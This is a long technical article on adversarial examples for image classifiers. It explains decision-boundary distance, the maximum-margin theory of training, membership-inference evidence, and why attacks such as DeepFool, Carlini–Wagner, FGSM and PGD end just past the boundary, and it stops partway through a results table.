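# Why adversarial examples lie closer than clean samples to a classifier's decision boundary

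## Decision boundaries, distances and the claim to be explained

An image classifier assigns an image to one of a fixed list of classes, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of object. Nearly all the classifiers in research on adversarial examples are deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic steps. Training adjusts the numerical weights in these steps until the outputs match the labels people gave to a set of example images. The network receives an image as a list of pixel values, which is a point in a space with one axis for each value. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 values. A small colour photograph from CIFAR-10 has 3,072, and a photograph from ImageNet, at the size networks usually receive, has 150,528.

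The network computes a score, or logit, for each class and predicts the class with the highest logit. All the inputs that receive the same prediction make up a class region. Regions meet at the decision boundary, which *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Mickisch, Assion and colleagues, 2020) defines as the set of inputs where two or more classes tie for the highest score.

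A deliberately chosen change, too small for a person to notice, can move an image across the decision boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, show a photograph that a network labels "whale" and a nearly identical copy that it labels "turtle". The copy is an adversarial example, the change is a perturbation, and the procedure that searches for the change is an attack. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. A fixed-budget attack looks for the perturbation that produces the worst result for the classifier within a set limit, the perturbation budget ε, even if a smaller perturbation would change the label.

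A clean sample is an unaltered image. It may come from the training set, from which the network learns, or from the test set, which researchers hold back to measure how well the network classifies images it wasn't trained on. Standard training uses only clean samples. It passes over the training set many times (each pass is an epoch) and usually adjusts the weights to lower the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Adversarial training generates new adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to label them correctly.

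### Distance in the input space and margin at the output

"Close to the boundary" can mean two things, and much of the disagreement in this field turns on keeping them apart. Write z_c(x) for the logit of class c at input x, and let y be the class that the network predicts for x. The logit margin is the lead of class y over its nearest rival:

m(x) = z_y(x) − max over c ≠ y of z_c(x)

It is positive inside the region of class y, zero on the boundary and negative beyond it. The boundary distance is the length of the smallest perturbation δ that brings the margin of that same class y down to zero:

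d(x) = min ‖δ‖ such that m(x + δ) = 0

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023) give these definitions in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* and stress that the logit margin is measured in the network's output space and the distance in its input space. A classifier is robust at x within ε if no perturbation of length ε or less changes its prediction. An input with a smaller boundary distance is therefore less robust, and the literature uses the two descriptions interchangeably.

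The length ‖δ‖ depends on the choice of norm, so distances measured in different norms can't be compared directly. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single colour value. Xu and colleagues train on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which allows every colour value to move by up to 8 of its 255 steps. If all 3,072 values move that far, the ℓ2 length of the perturbation is about 1.74, some 55 times the ℓ∞ figure.

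A classifier with two inputs and two classes makes all this concrete. Suppose the logit of class A minus the logit of class B is

f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂

so that the weight vector is w = (3, 4) and the boundary is the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 0. At the point x = (1, 0.5) the score is 3 + 2 = 5, and the classifier predicts A with a logit margin of 5. The fastest way down is straight against w. Each unit of ℓ2 length in that direction lowers the score by ‖w‖₂ = √(9 + 16) = 5, so the boundary distance is 5/5 = 1. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give the perturbation itself as −f(x)w/‖w‖₂², which here is (−0.6, −0.8). It lands on (0.4, −0.3), where the score is 1.2 − 1.2 = 0.

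In the ℓ∞ norm, the smallest move that reaches the boundary lowers both coordinates by the same amount t. The score falls by 7t and reaches zero at t = 5/7, or about 0.71. The divisor is now the sum of the absolute entries of w, 3 + 4 = 7, instead of its ℓ2 length.

Multiplying both weights by ten raises the score at x from 5 to 50 but does not move the line where the score is zero, so the boundary distance is still 1. A classifier can therefore become more confident about an input without the input being any farther from the boundary. In deep networks, the slope of the score also varies across the input space. Xu and colleagues accordingly warn that a larger logit margin does not necessarily mean a larger distance. This matters for any argument based on training, because the cross-entropy loss depends on the logits and contains no term for distance.

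### Bounds and estimates for deep networks

Finding the distance took one division for the linear classifier, but no comparable formula exists for a deep network. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. As long as the same units stay on, the network is linear and the distance is easy to find. But the number of possible on-off patterns doubles with every unit, and an exact method has to check every pattern that occurs around the input for a closer piece of the boundary.

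Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, proved that deciding whether a ReLU classifier has any adversarial example within a given radius is NP-complete, so no efficient general algorithm is known. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, showed that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can even guarantee a bound within a factor of roughly ln n of the true distance to the nearest adversarial example, where n is the number of neurons. Their proof covers distances in the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to the input.

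These are worst-case theorems, and a particular network may be easier. In practice, though, exact computation has been limited to small networks. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) trained an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons, because solvers at the time could handle only a few hundred. Marro and Lombardi later reached networks of up to about 80,000 parameters. They compared exact distances with those found by attacks, using roughly 2,300 test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, which took about 45,000 core-hours. They had to exclude an average of 12% of the MNIST cases and 16% of the CIFAR-10 cases because the solver had not reached the optimum.

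Almost every published boundary distance for a network of useful size is therefore a substitute, and the substitutes err in different directions.

A successful attack gives an upper bound on the distance to the boundary. If a perturbation of length 0.3 changes the label, the boundary lies no more than 0.3 away, because the path to the new point must cross it. DeepFool, an attack introduced by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, reuses the linear calculation above. It replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current point, steps to the boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. The method is greedy and isn't guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation that changes the label.

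How loose the bound is depends on the attack. For one MNIST network, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 0.2 of the image's length, while the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step of the same size for every image, needed 1.0. A reader who saw only the second figure would think the network five times as robust. Combining attacks gives a much tighter bound. Marro and Lombardi ran seven attacks and kept the nearest adversarial example that any of them found. The resulting distances were on average 4.09% above the exact distance on MNIST and 2.21% above it on CIFAR-10. This is reassuring, but their CIFAR-10 networks were weak (48–56% accuracy after standard training), and nobody can run the same check on a large modern network.

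Certification gives a lower bound on the distance to the boundary by proving that no perturbation shorter than some length can change the prediction. *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026) describes verification as certifying that a test point's distance to the boundary is at least ε. One such proof uses a Lipschitz constant, a number L that limits how much a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. If the logit margin against every rival class can fall by at most L per unit, the boundary is at least m(x)/L away. In the linear example L is 5 and the bound is 5/5 = 1, which is exact. In a deep network L has to cover the steepest point in the neighbourhood, so the bound can be far below the true distance. Multiplying the layers' constants together often gives a bound close to zero. The tighter methods of Weng and colleagues came within a factor of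 two to three of the exact distance on small networks, at more than 10,000 times the speed of an exact solver.

The CLEVER score estimates the Lipschitz lower bound but is not itself a bound of either kind. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) designed it, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, for networks too large to certify. For one input and one rival class, the procedure draws batches of random points from a ball of radius R around the input and computes the gradient of the logit difference at each point, which measures how steeply the difference changes there. The original experiments used 500 batches of 1,024 points. The procedure keeps the steepest value from each batch and fits a reverse Weibull distribution, a curve from extreme value theory with a finite upper end, to these maxima. That upper end is the estimate of L. The score for the rival class is the logit difference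 at the input divided by this estimate, and the score for the input is the smallest over all rival classes. The score is capped at R because, as *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) explains, the estimated constant might not hold outside the sampled ball.

The CLEVER score is too high if the sampled points miss the steepest spot. For 25% of the images on the ImageNet network Inception-v3, with the least likely class as the target, the score was larger than the ℓ2 distance that a strong attack had already achieved, which is impossible for a true lower bound. On two other ImageNet networks, this happened for 4% of the images. More often the score is too low. For one CIFAR-10 network, it averaged 0.072, while the same attack needed 0.195. Because the score's numerator is a logit difference, an input whose top two logits nearly tie will tend to receive a low score even if the slope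 around it is gentle and the boundary is somewhat further away.

### The claim and its two explanations

*Attack as Defense* (Zhao et al., 2021) gives the plainest statement of the claim that adversarial examples lie closer to the boundary than clean samples, and proposes using it to detect them. The detector attacks every input and treats it as adversarial if its label changes easily. This method depends on the observation that adversarial examples are "significantly less robust than benign ones", and the paper offers two reasons for the difference.

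One proposed reason is that training "progressively minimizes the loss" of clean samples and so leaves them "relatively far" from the boundary, while adversarial examples have never gone through this process. The other is that attackers look for perturbations too small to see, and this search yields "just-cross-boundary" examples, which lie only slightly past the boundary.

*Attack as Detection* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of the work, repeats both reasons and adds a step to the first. Over many epochs, the network learns features that most training samples share. Because a well-trained network generalises, other clean samples "from the same distribution" also end up far from the boundary.

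The word "relatively" matters in the first explanation because the claim compares two small distances. Clean images are also close to the boundary by everyday standards, or adversarial examples would be easy to see. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, DeepFool needed perturbations averaging only 0.19% of the length of the image vector.

The first explanation is also indirect, because it concerns samples used in training, whereas Zhao and colleagues took their clean samples from the test set. In the 2024 version, these were the first 100 MNIST test images that the network classified correctly. Test images did not contribute to the loss. The claim that clean training samples are far from the boundary therefore needs separate evidence from the claim that clean samples in general are, and the explanation assumes that generalisation links the two. A comparison on a finished network also cannot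 show whether training caused the clean samples' distance from the boundary. Testing this requires measuring the same images at several stages of training.

*Attack as Detection* also switches between two spaces. It places the distance "in the feature space", meaning the network's internal representation of an image, but tests this with CLEVER scores, which concern changes to the input. Training could move the classes far apart inside the network and still let a small change in pixels carry an image across the boundary.

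Researchers disagree about whether training increases boundary distance, since Mickisch and colleagues found that the boundary moved closer to both training and test images as standard training went on. They also disagree about whether adversarial examples have to lie close to the boundary or only tend to because of where common attacks stop.

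## The view that training moves clean samples away from the boundary

In its first explanation, *Attack as Defense* assumes that samples with low loss lie far from the decision boundary. The best argument for this assumption starts from the fact that cross-entropy loss never reaches zero, however well the network classifies a sample.

With two classes, a sample whose correct class leads by a logit margin m has the loss

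ℓ(m) = ln(1 + e^(−m))

The loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, on the boundary, where m = 0. It falls to 0.0067 at a margin of 5 and to 0.000045 at a margin of 10. Its slope is −1/(1 + e^m), the negative of the probability that the classifier gives the wrong class. That probability never reaches zero, so a larger margin always lowers the loss. If the loss only counted mistakes, it would stop falling once the label was right, and training would stop there. With more than two classes, the formula sums over all the wrong classes, and the loss still falls as the margin over each one grows.

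As the logits grow, the slope also shrinks faster for samples with larger margins. The slope for a sample with a margin of 5 is about 2.7 times as steep as for one with a margin of 6. If training multiplies all the logits by ten, the margins become 50 and 60, and the slope for the first sample is about 22,000 times as steep. The samples with the smallest margins therefore come to account for almost all of the gradient.

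### A lower loss without a larger distance

The loss can fall without the sample moving farther from the boundary. In the earlier linear example, with w = (3, 4) and x = (1, 0.5), doubling w raises the logit margin from 5 to 10 and cuts the loss from about 0.0067 to 0.000045, but the distance to the boundary stays at 1.

Loss and distance can even increase together. With w = (2, 1), the margin at the same point is 2.5 and the loss is 0.079, about twelve times the original figure. The distance also increases, to 2.5/√5, or about 1.12, because the boundary is now perpendicular to the line from the origin to x.

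The same trick works on a deep network. Doubling the weights and biases of the final layer doubles every logit, so tied classes stay tied and the boundary does not move. Once a network classifies its whole training set correctly, scaling up the final layer can bring the training loss as close to zero as desired without changing any sample's distance to the boundary. A low training loss alone is therefore not evidence that samples lie far from the boundary. A sound argument has to be based on the path that gradient descent takes, and show that following it moves the boundary as well as making the weights larger.

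### The maximum-margin theorem for linear classifiers

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) gave such an argument for linear classifiers in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. They studied gradient descent on the two-class loss above when some straight boundary through the origin separates the training samples perfectly. To simplify the notation, they reversed the sign of every sample in the second class, so that a weight vector w classifies sample xₙ correctly whenever w·xₙ is positive.

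Their proof first shows that the weights grow without limit. Some vector w* gives every sample a positive margin. Adding a small positive multiple of w* to any finite weight vector raises all the margins and lowers the loss, so the gradient is never zero at finite weights and training never converges to them. The remaining question is which direction the weights take as they grow.

Here the unequal pull of the samples matters. When the weights are long, the gradient is almost entirely a sum of the samples with the smallest margins, known as support vectors. The weight vector comes to consist of these samples too, since whatever it contained at the start becomes negligible. A weight vector built in this way from the nearest samples is the solution of a classical problem:

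ŵ = the shortest w for which w·xₙ ≥ 1 for every n

The boundary distance of xₙ is w·xₙ/‖w‖. Keeping all the margins at 1 or more while making w as short as possible therefore makes the smallest distance in the training set as large as possible, namely 1/‖ŵ‖. The theorem states that after t steps

w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t)

where ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset and grows no faster than ln ln t for the rest. The first term outgrows the second, so the direction of w(t) approaches that of ŵ from any starting point, provided the step size is small enough. Nobody has to put distance into the loss for this to happen.

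Soudry and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a dataset whose nearest samples in one class are (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5), with their mirror images in the other class. The horizontal axis already separates these four points, at distances of 1.5 and 0.5. Gradient descent turns the boundary towards the diagonal, where both distances are √2, or about 1.41. The diagonal is much farther than the horizontal axis from the second point, but slightly closer to the first. The theorem concerns only the smallest distance in the training set, so it does not guarantee that every sample moves away from the boundary.

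The improvement is also very slow. After t training steps, the gap between the smallest distance and its largest possible value is proportional to 1/ln t, while the loss is proportional to 1/t. Going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the loss about a thousandfold but only halves the gap. Late in training, nearly all of the fall in the loss comes from the weights growing longer, which left the distance at 1 in the example above.

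The group also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, and its weights grew similarly in scale. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the norm of its last weight layer doubled from 13.6 to 27.5, and the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003. On held-out images, the error rate fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but the loss more than doubled, from 0.52 to 1.18, because the network grew more confident about the images it still got wrong. A trend in the loss can therefore be misleading even about accuracy, and none of these figures measures distance to the decision boundary.

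The result depends on the training method. Adding momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, did not change the direction in the group's experiments. Adam, a popular method that adapts the step size for each weight separately, did not reach the maximum-margin boundary even after two million epochs on a stretched version of the dataset.

The theorem can also apply to the last layer of a deep network, if the layer's input features stop changing and a linear boundary separates them. The distance that grows is then measured in feature space, not in pixels. *Attack as Detection* also makes its claim about feature space.

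### Homogeneous networks and a different margin

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the theory to networks whose layers all train together. Their extension requires the network to be homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all its weights by c multiplies its output by c^L for some fixed L. ReLU networks without bias terms are homogeneous, with L equal to the number of layers.

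Since longer weights inflate the logits, the theorem concerns a normalised margin:

γ = q_min / ‖θ‖^L

Here q_min is the smallest logit margin in the training set and ‖θ‖ is the length of the vector of all the weights. Doubling the weights multiplies the numerator and denominator of γ by the same factor, so scaling alone can't raise γ.

Lyu and Li proved that once the training loss falls below a threshold that guarantees every training sample is correctly classified, a smoothed version of γ never decreases. The difference between the two tends to zero. For ReLU networks, the proof covers gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The result for ordinary steps requires smoother networks.

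Lyu and Li also showed that any limiting direction of the weights satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for the problem of finding the shortest weights that give every training sample a margin of at least 1. Every best solution must satisfy these conditions. For a linear classifier, only the best solution does, but for a deep network, worse solutions may satisfy them too. They note that it is easy to construct cases in which gradient descent misses the largest normalised margin.

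There is a bigger obstacle for the view under discussion, because γ is not a distance in the input space. A network with a single input and two weights is enough to show the difference:

f(x) = a·b·x

Let the training samples be x = 1 in one class and x = −1 in the other. For any positive a and b, the boundary is at x = 0 and both samples are at distance 1 from it. The normalised margin is ab/(a² + b²), which is 0.3 when a = 3 and b = 1. Under gradient flow, both weights grow while a² − b² stays fixed at 8, so a/b approaches 1 and the normalised margin rises towards 0.5. The theorem therefore holds in this example, but both samples stay at distance 1 from the boundary throughout training.

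A Lipschitz constant again connects the two quantities. If β is that constant for the network with its weights rescaled to unit length, every correctly classified training sample lies at least γ/β from the boundary. In the two-weight network, β rises exactly as fast as γ, so the bound stays at 1. In a linear classifier, β is always 1, so the simpler theorem does apply to distance. In a deep network, training can raise or lower β, and theorists have since proved that gradient flow can converge to a non-robust network even when a robust one exists.

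Lyu and Li tested whether longer training increases distance from the boundary in practice. They trained a convolutional network without bias terms (except in its first layer) on MNIST for 10,000 epochs, raising the learning rate as the loss fell to keep progress from stalling. They saved five versions of the network during training. The first, from epoch 38, classified every training image correctly and had a loss of about 10⁻¹⁰. By the last version, the loss was about 10⁻⁸⁸² and the normalised margin, here computed with the product of the layers' norms, had grown about 21-fold.

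At each point they ran a strong minimum-norm attack and recorded what share of images needed an ℓ2 perturbation longer than a given length. On the training images, the last network did clearly better than the first at every length, but most of the gain came early. At some lengths above about 0.3, the last network did no better than those saved at epochs 75 to 935. On the test images, the five networks were almost indistinguishable at lengths below about 0.2, and the later ones did better above that. Test accuracy fell from 99.3% to 99.1%.

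This supports the view, including for test images. But the distances did not grow at the same rate as the normalised margin. Lyu and Li suspect this is because the local Lipschitz constant was also changing. The training regime was also extreme. With an ordinary constant learning rate, the normalised margin after 10,000 epochs was less than a sixth as large. The comparison begins with a network that already fits its training set, so it does not show what happens to the distances before epoch 38.

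### Training images against unseen images

The most direct evidence about trained samples comes from research on privacy. In a membership inference attack, someone tries to find out whether an image is a member of a network's training set. If training on an image pushes the boundary away from it, members should be harder than non-members to perturb into another class.

Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, turned this idea into an attack that needs only the predicted labels. Their argument starts with a linear classifier, where a sample's distance to the boundary is its logit divided by ‖w‖. Because ‖w‖ is the same for every sample, confidence and distance rank the samples identically. They conjectured that roughly the same holds for deep networks. The scaling counterexample does not refute this conjecture, because it compares two classifiers,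 whereas a membership attack compares samples on a single classifier.

*Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* (Li and Zhang, 2020) reports the largest difference in distance to the boundary between images used in training and those that were not. Li and Zhang trained six small convolutional networks on between 100 and 3,000 CIFAR-10 images. They estimated distances with HopSkipJump, an attack that starts from a misclassified image and moves along the boundary towards the original. For the most overfitted network, the mean ℓ2 distance was 1.0755 for training images and 0.1102 for the others, a ratio of almost ten.

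The images were shuffled at random before being divided, so the two groups should not differ in any other systematic way. The difference can therefore be attributed to training on an image, which a comparison between clean and adversarial inputs could not establish. But it describes only the end of training, so the boundary could have moved closer to both groups over time and ended up less close to the images used in training.

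The network behind the ratio of ten also learned from only 100 images (a normal CIFAR-10 network learns from 50,000) and misclassified most of the images it had not seen. An image that the network already gets wrong needs no perturbation, so Li and Zhang's algorithm gives it a distance of zero, which lowers the average.

Their results allow a rough correction for misclassified images. A baseline attack that calls an image a member whenever the network classifies it correctly reached an AUC of 0.815 on this network. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, with ties counted as half. For this baseline, it equals one half plus half the difference between training and test accuracy, so that difference is 63 percentage points. If the network classified all 100 training images correctly, it got only 37% of the unseen ones right. If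 the published mean includes the zeros for misclassified images, the average distance for correctly classified non-members is 0.1102/0.37, or about 0.30. Members would still be about 3.6 times as far from the boundary, so misclassified images explain a large part of the ratio but not all of it.

Besides running attacks, Li and Zhang computed certified radii, the distances within which an image's label provably cannot change. They used randomised smoothing, which classifies many copies of an image, each with random noise added, and takes the most common label. The more lopsided the vote, the larger the certified radius. The guarantee holds for this noise-averaged classifier, not for the original network. The average radii on CIFAR-10 were as follows.

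| Training images | Members | Non-members | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1392 | 0.1201 | 1.16 |
| 2,000 | 0.1866 | 0.1447 | 1.29 |
| 1,500 | 0.1398 | 0.1170 | 1.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.1808 | 0.1190 | 1.52 |
| 500 | 0.1036 | 0.1032 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.1814 | 0.0909 | 2.00 |

Members had the larger average certified radius in all six networks, and in 23 of the 24 networks that Li and Zhang trained on four datasets. But the differences are far smaller than the differences in attack distance, and the network with 500 training images shows almost none. Even the twofold difference in the last row is weak evidence. If misclassified images count as zero here too, and the noise-averaged classifier is about as accurate as the network itself, the difference in accuracy alone would make the members' average 2.7 times as large (1/0.37). Correctly classified non-members might then have larger certified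 radii than members.

Xu (2023), in *Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance*, removed this problem by testing only images that the network classified correctly. This lowered the AUC of boundary distance from 0.822 to 0.727 for a CIFAR-10 network trained on 5,000 images, and from 0.698 to 0.629 for one trained on the full 50,000. The figure of 0.629 is probably the best available guide to ordinary training. It means that a correctly classified training image lies farther from the boundary than a correctly classified image from outside the training set about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

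The averages still differ in the expected direction, but the two distributions overlap heavily, and the difference disappears among the most distant images. When Xu set the threshold so that 1% of non-members exceeded it, 0.8% of members did.

HopSkipJump often overestimates the distance to the boundary, which could make a real difference look smaller. For 93 of 200 images, the boundary point it found was more than 10% farther away than the nearest one Xu could find, mostly because it had started out towards the wrong class. But a more careful search that tried several classes raised the AUC for the 50,000-image network only from 0.629 to 0.638, so measurement error doesn't explain why the difference is small.

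*OSLO* (Peng, Maji and colleagues, 2024) found a similar overlap for a ResNet18 classifier trained on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images. The test sample had equal numbers of members and non-members. Of the 4.4% of images farthest from the boundary by HopSkipJump's estimate, 39% were non-members.

They attribute the overlap to differences between images. Some images are easy and lie far from the boundary whether or not the network trained on them, while others are hard and stay close even after training. Comparing group averages mixes this variation with the effect of training. A better test is whether the same image is harder to perturb when the network has trained on it than when it hasn't.

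Peng and colleagues based their own attack on that comparison. They trained other networks on separate images and gave each test image just enough perturbation to fool those networks. They then ran the perturbed image through the target network once. If the target still classified it correctly, they took the image to be a member of the training set. At a setting that caught 5% of the members on CIFAR-10, 96.2% of the images they flagged were members. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, they caught 44.7% of the members, and 92.0% of the images they flagged were members. Training on an image thus seems to protect that image, and more consistently than raw distances show. The evidence is indirect, because a perturbation designed on other networks may fail on the target even if a shorter one in another direction would succeed.

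The effect grows with overfitting in all these experiments. Li and Zhang found that members needed larger perturbations in networks trained on fewer images. Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that every membership attack they tried on CIFAR-10 became weaker as the training set grew from 100 images to 10,000. Misclassified non-members account for part of this trend, but the AUC that Xu measured on correctly classified images also rose as the training set shrank.

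The maximum-margin theorem suggests why. Every training sample constrains where the boundary can go, so removing samples can increase but never reduce the largest achievable minimum distance between the boundary and the samples. A network with 100 images to separate has much more room to stay away from all of them than one with 50,000. The theorem does not strictly apply to Li and Zhang's networks, because they are nonlinear and trained with Adam.

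Members tend to lie farther from the boundary than non-members, but *XposedMIA* (2026), which estimates boundary distances with tools designed to explain a network's predictions, reports that this order sometimes reverses. Its attack therefore uses a calibration set to decide whether large or small distances indicate membership. The paper lists the shape of the boundary, the difficulty of the samples and the explanation method as possible causes, so some reversals may be measurement errors. *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (2026) also avoids relying on raw distance. Its comparison attack moves each sample towards a fixed reference point, records where the label changes, and evaluates the resulting distance relative to those for the same sample on other networks.

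The link to overfitting fits poorly with the explanation in *Attack as Detection*, which relies on generalisation to extend the benefit of training from training images to other clean images. Training on an image affects its distance from the boundary most in networks that generalise badly, and in those networks the effect mostly doesn't extend to unseen images. In networks that generalise well, training images and unseen images lie at similar distances from the boundary, which could be because training moved both groups away from it or because it moved neither.

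## The view that attacks end just past the boundary because they stop at the first flip

The second explanation in *Attack as Defense* concerns how attacks work and needs no assumption about training. Attackers usually want a perturbation that is small, hard to see, quick to find or aimed at a particular class. According to the paper, they often neglect the robustness of the result while pursuing these goals. Many attacks stop once the label has changed, because going further only makes the perturbation larger. How far past the boundary they stop depends on the procedure.

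### Attacks that look for the smallest change

At each step, DeepFool makes a linear approximation of the classifier and moves to the approximation's nearest boundary, stopping when the label changes. It calculates the distance to each rival class's boundary by dividing the gap between the rival's logit and the original class's logit by the length of the gap's gradient. The nearest boundary isn't always the one with the class that has the second-highest logit. A rival whose logit is 5 behind, with a gap gradient of length 5, is at distance 1, while a rival only 3 behind, with a gap gradient of length 2, is at distance 1.5.

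DeepFool's steps often converge to a point on the boundary without crossing it. For example, if a classifier has a single input and the score f(x) = x² − 1, DeepFool moves from x = 3, where the score is 8 and the slope is 6, to 1.67, then to 1.13, 1.01 and 1.00003. It gets closer to the boundary at x = 1 but stays on the side where it started. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore multiply the final perturbation by 1.02, which here moves the point across the boundary to about 0.96.

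For the linear classifier used earlier, with f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ and x = (1, 0.5), a single round reaches the boundary at (0.4, −0.3). The extra 2% moves the point to (0.388, −0.316), where the score is −0.1. Since the score changes by 5 per unit of distance from the boundary, the adversarial example lies 0.02 past it, while the clean point was fifty times as far away, at distance 1.

That factor of fifty is the same for every input to every two-class linear classifier, even one with random weights, because the overshoot is always 2% of the distance to the boundary. A large gap between clean samples and their DeepFool copies is therefore not evidence that training moved the clean samples.

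A similar argument covers any classifier and any attack. Suppose a clean image x lies at distance d(x) from the boundary, and an attack changes its label with a perturbation of length ρ, producing x′. On the straight path back from x′ to x, the last stretch of length d(x) lies inside the original class region. The path must therefore leave the adversarial class before that stretch begins, so

d(x′) ≤ ρ − d(x)

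The right-hand side is how much longer the perturbation is than the shortest possible one. An attack that is better at finding small perturbations must therefore produce adversarial examples closer to the boundary. Marro and Lombardi combined several attacks on small networks, so the adversarial examples they found were, on average, at most about 4% (MNIST) and 2% (CIFAR-10) as far from the boundary as the clean images.

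Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner built the trade-off between size and success directly into the attack that bears their names, which they introduced in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). For a target class t, the ℓ2 version looks for the image x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · max(0, max over i ≠ t of z_i(x′) − z_t(x′))

The first term penalises the size of the perturbation. The second penalises any class that still has a higher logit than the target, and it falls to zero as soon as the target ties for the lead. From then on, only the first term is left, and it pulls the image back towards the original. (A further setting, the confidence κ, can require the target to lead by some margin. It is zero in all the comparisons below.)

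The linear example has an exact solution. If the attack moves the point a distance s straight towards the boundary, the objective is s² + 5c(1 − s) up to s = 1, and s² after that. When c is below 0.4, the minimum is at s = 2.5c, which is short of the boundary, so the attack fails. When c is 0.4 or more, the minimum stays at s = 1, exactly on the boundary.

A deep network has no such formula, so the attack relies on gradient descent and a search over c. In one of Carlini and Wagner's tests, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and with c above 1 it always succeeded but became less effective. The search therefore looks for the smallest c that works, according to *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*. The code in *l2_attack.py*, derived from the original, Carlini (2016), tries nine values of c with up to 10,000 descent steps for each. According to a comment beside the learning rate,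 larger values "converge faster to less accurate results". Users can also fix c to save time, according to the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016).

The ideal solution is on the boundary itself, so these settings determine how far past it the result ends up. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes examples made with κ = 0 as only weakly misclassified, and notes that another slight perturbation may undo the misclassification.

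The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) is designed to change as few pixels as possible. It computes which pixels would most increase the target class's score and decrease the others, changes those pixels by a fixed amount, and then recalculates. It stops when the network predicts the target class or when it reaches a limit on the number of changed pixels.

JSMA does not refine its result, so its precision depends on its step size. The image is still outside the target class before the last step, so the boundary lies along that step, and the adversarial example can't be farther past the boundary than the step's length. The same limit applies to any attack that takes fixed steps and stops at the flip. With steps of 0.3, such an attack on the linear example would cross the boundary on its fourth step and stop 0.2 past it, ten times as far as DeepFool.

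### Attacks with a fixed step or budget

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) has no stopping rule at all. It computes the gradient of the loss once and moves every pixel value by ε in whichever direction increases the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(x, y))

A fixed-step attack never checks whether the label has changed. In the linear example, a step of ℓ2 length 1.5 straight towards the boundary ends at (0.1, −0.7), where the score is −2.5. This point is 0.5 past the boundary, 25 times as far past it as DeepFool's result.

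The same step is too short to bring a point that starts 2 from the boundary up to it, but it moves a point that starts 0.5 away to 1.0 past the boundary, twice its original distance. With a fixed step in a linear classifier, the clean samples closest to the boundary produce the adversarial examples farthest from it. Whenever a clean sample's distance is less than half the step, its adversarial example lies farther from the boundary than it does, the reverse of the usual order.

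Using one value of ε for a whole dataset makes this worse, because ε has to be large enough for the most resistant images. To compare FGSM with DeepFool, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues chose the smallest ε that changed the labels of 90% of the images. On GoogLeNet, FGSM's perturbations were on average about 25 times as long as DeepFool's. On some datasets, even a very large ε left some images correctly classified, since a single gradient direction may not lead across the boundary.

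The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats the FGSM update with a smaller step α and, after each step, clips the result so that no pixel value differs from the original by more than ε. Projected gradient descent (PGD) works similarly but usually begins at a random point within ε of the original. Both can stop at the first flip or run for a set number of steps. With a set number of steps, they keep changing the image after the label has flipped, because cross-entropy loss continues to rise as the correct class loses probability.

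Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, compared an attack limited to a fixed distance with a direct search for the nearest boundary point. Their network distinguished ships from planes in CIFAR-10, using 200 numbers that summarised each image instead of its pixels. For one ship, the nearest boundary point they found was 0.178 away, while an attack that minimised the loss for "plane" within a distance of 0.5 ended 0.494 away. For another image, whose nearest boundary point was 2.14 away, an attack with the same limit could not produce an adversarial example.

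The attack moved the ship image in a direction only 12.7 degrees from the shortest route to the boundary. If the boundary there were flat, the adversarial example would lie about 0.30 past it, farther from it than the clean image was. But Yousefzadeh and O'Leary found strongly curved boundaries in this network and did not measure the adversarial example's distance from them, so 0.30 is only a rough estimate.

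### CLEVER scores after four attacks

*Attack as Defense* compares clean and adversarial inputs, using CLEVER scores to estimate their distance from the decision boundary. It attacks the first 100 images of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets with FGSM, BIM, JSMA and the Carlini–Wagner attack. An untargeted CLEVER score, which covers all rival classes, took about 1,150 seconds to compute for each CIFAR-10 input. At that rate, the 500 scores for CIFAR-10 would take almost a week on a single graphics card.

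The average scores were as follows. "Ratio" is the clean average divided by the average for that attack.

| Input | MNIST score | Ratio | CIFAR-10 score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3.5572 | – | 0.3851 | – |
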